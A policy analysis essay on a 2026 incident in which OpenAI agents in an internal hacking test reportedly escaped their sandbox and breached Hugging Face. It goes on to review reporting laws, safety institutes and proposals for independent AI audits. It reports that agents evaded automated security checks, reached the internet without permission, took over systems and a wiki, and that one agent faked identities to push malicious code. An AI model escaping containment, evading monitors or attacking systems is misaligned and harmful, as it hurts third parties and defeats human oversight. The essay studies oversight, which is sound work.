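In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test escaped the test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to steal the answers. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, though nobody had told them to attack another company. All three routes were already operating in some form, so the breach is a useful case for judging them.

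### Eight weeks from first warning to disclosure

Most of the early dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

- **Around May 26:** An OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **July 5:** OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal system, and shut that system down. It resumed hacking tests on July 7.
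- **July 11 to 13:** Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. It had already told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.
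- **July 20:** After another internal alert, OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face.
- **July 21:** OpenAI told the public.
- **August 2:** The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers.
- **August 10:** A California official told a state hearing that the law hadn't required a report.
- **August 24:** The AI Office sent its first formal requests to AI developers, and Alabama announced a subpoena to OpenAI.
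- **October 9:** News broke that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **November:** The Commission asked both companies further questions, and California sued OpenAI.

OpenAI told the victim the same day it understood what had happened, and told the public the next day. It was much slower to act on the earlier warnings, and admits that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

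### Who told the authorities, and did they have to?

OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. When The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had reported the matter, the FBI declined to comment.

Accounts of what the EU knew conflict. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But Commission officials told reporters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before going public, as reported by Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. (Anthropic had disclosed the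 day before that its models had hacked three organisations during tests.)

Benifei may not have known about the private warning. The warning can't have given the Commission much time in OpenAI's case, because the company made the connection only a day before it published. His wider complaint also stands, since the Commission depended on OpenAI to tell it.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the incident. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that this duty starts only when a model reaches the market. The model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

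The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, complicates that defence because OpenAI had released it publicly on July 9, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI could reply that testing the model internally with safeguards off is different from selling it, but a regulator could argue that a developer who sells a model should report what that model does in the lab.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said at the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. According to KQED, the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is debatable, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and this one measured hacking. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to show a material increase in catastrophic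 risk.

A reporting deadline wouldn't have made much difference in July, because OpenAI went public within a day, but it could have made more difference in May. If California had required companies to report harmless escapes within its usual 15 days, the first report would have been due around June 10, a month before the attack. Officials might not have known what to do with it, but OpenAI would have had to investigate the escape properly and explain it. The company says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents hadn't understood how its agents were working together. British ministers are now considering a duty to report near misses, which would cover harmless escapes.

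### OpenAI's controls before and after

No outsider could have stopped the test in June, because few people outside OpenAI would have known it was running. The company had the information and the authority to stop it, and its staff made the wrong decision. Competition may have contributed, but OpenAI's account reads more like ordinary misjudgement, which a penalty for skipping safety tests might not have prevented.

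After the breach, OpenAI acted more forcefully, stopping all training and use of the research model on July 25. It then paused some frontier development for two weeks in August, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), and promised tighter network controls, more monitoring and a central process for handling incidents.

In September OpenAI's containment failed again, and another agent got onto the live internet. This time the company was much more willing to stop, and it halted training of its most capable models.

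OpenAI also let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, assess the models' behavior. The groups found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid people. OpenAI's own report also included embarrassing details, such as the fact that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Other developers can learn from these findings, but OpenAI decided whom to invite and what to share.

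### What could the institutes have done?

AISI had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were getting better at long, complicated cyber operations. OpenAI (2026) cited this evaluation when it disclosed the breach, and said the incident implied that such abilities worked in real-world settings. So AISI had measured the right danger, but testing how well a model hacks doesn't show whether its developer's containment is strong enough to hold it.

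CAISI tested GPT-5.6 shortly before its July release. During that government review, OpenAI's monitoring raised the June 27 alert and agents took over one of the company's internal systems. An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have noticed, but one who received a copy of the model would have had no reason to look. An institute was even less likely to examine the prototype, because institutes mostly test models that companies plan to release.

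Days after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI also had a containment problem. Between July 25 and 28, it ran 122 cyber tests in which agents had internet access, and it recorded 19 unauthorised actions across ten of them, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI later paused its riskiest tests, but the episode makes it hard to argue that having a government run the test would have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

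Under CAISI's October guidance, the Hugging Face attack would count as a control incident, and a company should verify containment before letting agents resume work. OpenAI had fixed some weaknesses before restarting its tests on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day. A more thorough check might have prevented the attack, although a company in a hurry could still skip that check.

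### What did the AI Office ask?

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the August requests covered more than Hugging Face, but included a question about whether models ran in environments they couldn't break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the Commission documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) dates the requests about the breaches to October. On October 9 the Commission also convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel on loss-of-control incidents.

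The November questions were more specific. Uuk, summarising a report by Rapporteur, lists what the Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

The first question may be the most valuable, because the public knows only about the incidents that companies chose to reveal or outsiders found. A company that gives the Commission a false count risks a fine.

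Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. A spokesperson for the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

### The American states reach for older laws

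By August 4, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama, a member of the group, then issued its subpoena. Most of these states have no frontier AI law, but their attorneys general could still demand evidence before the AI Office sent its first formal request.

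California also had leverage through a binding agreement with OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, approved the company's corporate restructuring in 2025 under that agreement, which included security commitments such as an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, quotes Bonta as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". SB 53 has played a smaller public role than laws written for other purposes, even in Bonta's November lawsuit.

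### Bad design or bad timing?

| Route | What it could have required | What it did require | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | A halt after any of the earlier warnings | Only a brief halt to hacking tests in early July | Training pauses, tighter controls and a new incident process |
| Institutes | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement | Nothing | AISI tightened its own tests; CAISI published voluntary guidance |
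| EU law | Reports and adequate security, if the duties cover internal tests | Unclear; the AI Office couldn't yet enforce them | Formal questions, with investigations possible |
| California law | A report, under a broader definition of an incident | No report | A lawsuit and proposals for a stronger law |

Timing partly explains the EU's response. Its safety duties had applied since August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't investigate or fine a developer until twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. Europe's Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and accused Europe of responding with silence, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Commission officials said the next day that they were talking to both companies.

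The missing powers explain only part of the delay. The first formal requests went out 34 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the AI Office had held its powers for the last 22 of those days. August holidays and informal talks may also have slowed it down. If the same breach had happened in September, the AI Office could have demanded documents immediately, but it would still have faced the argument that the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, which is a problem in the Act's design that waiting won't fix.

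California's SB 53 failed almost entirely because of its design. It had been in force for more than six months, but lawmakers had deliberately narrowed it. An analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited some categories of critical safety incident to those "that actually result in harm". Lawmakers had reasons to avoid too many trivial reports, but the narrower definition left out an attack on another company's live systems. New York borrowed much of California's text, so its law may have the same gap when it takes effect in January, despite a shorter reporting deadline.

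The institutes were also limited by how they were set up, since even a longer-established AISI or CAISI would have needed permission to examine OpenAI's internal tests. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. It also recommends that the Commission clarify how its rules apply to serious incidents that occur before a model reaches the market.

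### Would OpenAI have disclosed a breach that nobody noticed?

We can't tell from the Hugging Face case whether OpenAI would have disclosed the breach voluntarily, because Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it before OpenAI understood its own role. When the companies compared notes on July 20, Hugging Face had already found traces that pointed to OpenAI. By then OpenAI had little chance of keeping the breach secret, though it may well have disclosed it anyway.

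A second incident is less encouraging. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages to one another over two months. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, weeks after its leaders had found out. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company filed with the Commission, which wouldn't say when it received the report. Nobody had shown any measurable harm, so it's unclear which deadline applied, if any.

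One breach is also too little evidence to tell how often escapes happen. Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes within about two weeks of OpenAI, which suggests the problem was not unique to one lab. Other developers may have had better containment, run fewer dangerous tests, failed to notice an escape or kept quiet about one. A reporting law would help with escapes that developers keep quiet about, but they can't report one they haven't noticed.

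## Can the routes be combined, and who should have the final say?

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company had the information, the institutes had testing expertise, and only governments could have compelled anyone to act. A combined system would give each job to whoever does it best. The EU's Code of Practice is already a combined system, since developers helped shape the procedures they use to show a regulator that they comply.

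In the United States, the argument is now more about who decides after outsiders check developers than about whether they should check them. In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). The same month, a letter to Senate leaders posted by ARI (2026) also called for mandatory, independent audits, but insisted that government set the standards. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verifiers, found that Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block a model, while OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role.

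### Company practice as a legal minimum

The most detailed American design is the August 2026 blueprint by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Under it, each large developer would write its own safety framework, as the state laws require, but a federal regulator would set the minimum every framework must meet.

A framework would cover five dangers: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models acting outside human control. For each danger, the developer would describe its tests, explain why they are good enough, and state which results would make it respond and when it would notify the government.

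The regulator would then base its minimum standards on developers' published commitments, CAISI's technical analysis, outside research and the findings of inspections. Suppose three of five developers already test their models' hacking abilities with safeguards off. The regulator could require the other two to do the same, since the first three have shown it is feasible. It could also require more than any company currently does.

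This could discourage a developer from demonstrating an expensive safeguard, because it may soon have to provide that safeguard permanently. But a leading developer may welcome a higher minimum standard that also applies to its rivals, and inspectors would make a safeguard harder to hide.

### Two checks and three phases

Checking compliance means comparing what a developer did with what it promised in its framework, while checking adequacy means deciding whether the promise was good enough. A developer that kept a weak promise would pass a compliance check but should still fail one for adequacy.

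ARI would eventually let independent verifiers help to check compliance. It would never let them decide adequacy, because that decision shapes public policy. The checking of compliance would change in three phases:

| Phase | Who checks compliance for each danger |
|---|---|
| One | Government |
| Two | Government and a verifier that the developer chooses |
| Three | One verifier that the developer chooses and another that the government assigns |

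Verifiers could start work on a danger only after an official such as the commerce secretary certified that enough of them were competent to handle it. Hacking might therefore reach the second phase years before manipulation does. The government would keep doing some inspections in every phase so that its staff stayed skilled enough to repeat a verifier's work.

ARI designed the plan to work even if a healthy market of verifiers never appears. The drawback is that the plan needs the most government experts in phase one, before verifiers can share the work.

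### Stopping a model for 72 hours

Standards can't cover every danger, so ARI would let a few named senior officials halt a model's development, internal use or release. They could also order specific fixes or recall a model. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court decided, up to a limit that Congress would set. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the losing side could appeal.

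The halt could therefore last much longer than 72 hours, but the government would have to defend it to a judge, which it never had to do for its June controls on Anthropic's models.

Another part of the blueprint could delay models more often. If a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI wants development or deployment to stop until they resolve it. Congress would need to add a deadline, because the blueprint sets none and an ordinary disagreement could hold up a model for longer than an emergency would.

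### A market for regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose giving private organisations a much larger role. In their model, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every developer must hire one, but can choose which one and switch. The regulator decides how to test, writes detailed rules and may collect fines.

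They think this would solve two problems. Legislatures can't write technical rules fast enough, while companies that write their own aren't accountable to the public. A market would reward people for inventing better tests, and the licence would keep them working towards public goals.

Their main example is biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would license testing companies whose methods gave "high confidence" that a model didn't help terrorists make certain toxins. The panel would keep reviewing those methods, and a testing company that fell short could lose its licence. The testing companies would compete on cost and efficiency but, in theory, not on leniency, because they would all have to achieve the same outcome.

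The theory works best when the government can measure the outcome. It can count crashes among self-driving cars, for instance, but not the biological attacks that a testing company prevented, and withdrawing a licence after an attack would be far too late. The panel would therefore have to judge the testing methods, which is much of the technical work that the market was meant to do for the government.

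A regulator would also have few customers in frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers could not sustain real competition, and that five might not either. ARI would cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer. Suppose the cap is 25%, and five developers each need two verifiers for hacking. If every job pays the same and the verifiers have no other income, each verifier needs at least four clients, so the ten jobs can support only two verifiers. Both would have to check every developer, so there would be no other verifier for a developer to choose or the government to assign.

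A regulatory market looks more promising for the thousands of hospitals, banks and employers that use AI. It could also help smaller countries, because several governments could license the same private regulator, so developers wouldn't face a different test in each country. Connecticut will try a modest version, with up to five verifiers whose approval would help companies in court, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

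### One hacking test, from draft to appeal

Suppose ARI's plan has reached phase three, and a developer wants to release a model that may be able to break into company networks. The example below fills in the details that the plan leaves open.

1. CAISI drafts the test with advice from developers and intelligence agencies. The model gets 12 attempts at a simulated network, with its safeguards off and a fixed amount of computation. The regulator adopts this as a minimum standard. It publishes the method but keeps the network's design secret.
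2. The developer runs the test before release. Its framework says that three successes will trigger extra safeguards.
3. Two verifiers repeat the test. The one the developer chose records two successes, and the one the government assigned records nine. If both ran it in the same way, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.
4. The regulator investigates the gap, as ARI recommends for any marked difference. Its own examiners run the test again and record eight successes. A verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.
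5. The model has crossed the threshold, so the developer must add the safeguards it promised. Government examiners then decide whether those safeguards are strong enough for this model. They think not, and the release waits.
6. If the developer releases the model anyway and severe harm is imminent, a named official can halt it. The government then has 72 hours to go to court, where the developer can contest the evidence.

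A developer would wait longer to get before a judge under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary, who issued the order, would have 30 days to decide the outcome. The developer could go to federal court only after a final order, unless it had a constitutional claim. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it.

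ARI's version is fairer to the developer, but a judge would have to assess classified hacking results within days. Without its own security-cleared technical experts, the court would probably defer to the government.

The FRONTIER Act would do more to settle who in government has the final say. It would forbid any other official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, except through this procedure. If the act had been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its controls on Anthropic on other grounds.

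The bill is weaker on judging whether safeguards are adequate, which it leaves largely to verifiers that developers hire. It defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a private company would weigh benefits such as new medicines against a chance of mass deaths. ARI is right to keep that decision with the government, since the public can't vote a verifier out.

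### Banks, auditors and aircraft

ARI modelled its standing inspection team on the Federal Reserve's continuous supervision of the largest American banks. The comparison fits in that both industries have a few large firms that could harm people who never dealt with them, and in both much of the evidence is confidential.

But bank supervisors can measure a bank's capital, and they have many past failures to learn from. Nobody has an equivalent measure for loss of control. Constant supervision also doesn't guarantee action. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not been forceful enough. The government could still protect the bank's depositors afterwards, but it couldn't recall a model's weights once they were published.

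ARI's proposal for supervising verifiers borrows from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies. Congress created the board in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for other work. The lesson that auditors need oversight applies well to AI.

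The auditing itself is less similar, because an accountant compares a company's records with settled rules, while an AI verifier has to predict what a model might do, without settled rules. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late unless records are made as events happen. Companies routinely record payments, but a developer may not keep a full log of what its agents do. Keeping such logs would be cheap, and developers should be required to do it before any audit of the logs is required.

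In July, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) think this structure could work, but note that a FINRA inspection has never produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every frontier model would quickly produce such information, and foreign spies would want to infiltrate it.

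Aviation is the most popular comparison, but it may also be the most misleading. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that if Boeing found a structural problem during testing, it wouldn't be alone in deciding whether the plane was ready to fly. That is true in principle, but the American aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people. A regulator short of experts can come to depend on the company it is supposed to check, even in an industry with a century of experience.

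### Who pays the verifier?

Nguyen and colleagues compare verifiers that depend on the developers they check to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies selling securities paid for the ratings.

There is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. A model's tendency to deceive is also much harder to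 measure than smoke from a factory.

ARI would use many of the same remedies. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, verifiers would rotate, and staff would face limits on moving between verifiers and developers. In phase two the developer would still choose its verifier, so the main protection would be the government's parallel inspection. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* goes further by having an independent fund choose and pay the assessors.

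Legal liability could also encourage verifiers to be careful. The FRONTIER Act would protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. ARI would allow some protection while the government inspects alongside verifiers, then reduce it as the verifiers take over the inspections.

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risked their own money on each safety judgement. But the market for cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way for insurers to verify their customers' security, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. An insurer also can't lose more than its own capital, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $50 billion or $5 trillion.

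### Should the same body advise and punish?

ARI's regulator would write standards, inspect developers, accredit verifiers and impose penalties. ARI would accept either one department doing all of this or several sharing it. A single body would have the most information and could act quickly, but developers might tell it less. That is also the main worry in Britain's dispute over a separate regulator. ARI's rules for quarterly reports on automated AI research partly address this worry by letting developers correct honest mistakes in the reports without punishment and never penalizing them just for disclosing the truth.

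A second problem, which candour wouldn't solve, is that a regulator has a reason to defend its own test after the test misses something. A regulator in the Commerce Department would also belong to an organisation whose job is to promote American business. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

Nguyen and colleagues propose separating the work by who funds it. Only neutral funders would pay for writing the standards, AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. In a simpler separation, CAISI would draft tests and advise developers, while another office decided on penalties. That would protect most of the trust CAISI has built without creating several new organisations.

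### Could weak practices become law?

Any system that builds on company practice may turn an untested habit into a legal requirement. Under Hassabis's plan, review would begin voluntarily and become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. But it is hard to decide what would count as proof. If no catastrophe happens in the first two years, the reviews may have worked, or the models may not have been dangerous enough to test the reviews.

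Third-party checks have disappointed before. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the digital rights group CDT, cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Krywko reports that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

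ARI's rule that standards may never make the public less safe adds to this risk. The regulator could replace an outdated test, but it would have to be confident that the replacement was at least as protective. A nearly useless test might stay in force for years because nobody could prove it was useless. One solution is to make the duty to test permanent but give each test an expiry date. The regulator could then renew a test only if it still separated dangerous models from safer ones.

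Nguyen and colleagues suggest certifying a developer's process and its continuous monitoring, instead of giving one model a single score. They also want any new body to admit that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. That is sensible, but a court may be reluctant to uphold a halt based on a test that its own designers call provisional.

### When everyone is responsible

The strongest objection to combining the routes is that nobody may feel responsible for the result. If a developer, two verifiers and a government examiner all approve a model, each can assume that the others would have caught a mistake, and blame them afterwards. In 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. Manufacturers, builders, private certifiers and public officials all had some part in the safety of its cladding. The lead lawyer for the public inquiry described their evidence as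 a "merry-go-round of buck-passing". A single regulator with complete authority would at least know that the public would blame it.

Supporters of overlapping checks, such as Brundage, reply that overlap protects against the failure or capture of any one checker. This is true if the checks are independent. Suppose a developer, a verifier and the government each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they all use the same flawed test, they may miss it together 20% of the time, and their three approvals will make the result look more reliable than it is. A combined system should therefore require a common minimum test but expect each checker to add its own methods.

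Clear rules about who decides what can answer much of the rest of the objection. Under ARI's plan, passing an inspection would not protect a developer from lawsuits, so the developer would remain responsible for its model. The government would decide how much risk was acceptable, and a court would decide whether an emergency order could continue. But if Congress split the regulator's work between departments, it would have to name the department that rules on adequacy. Otherwise, a model could go on sale while an examiner waited for two departments to respond to a warning.
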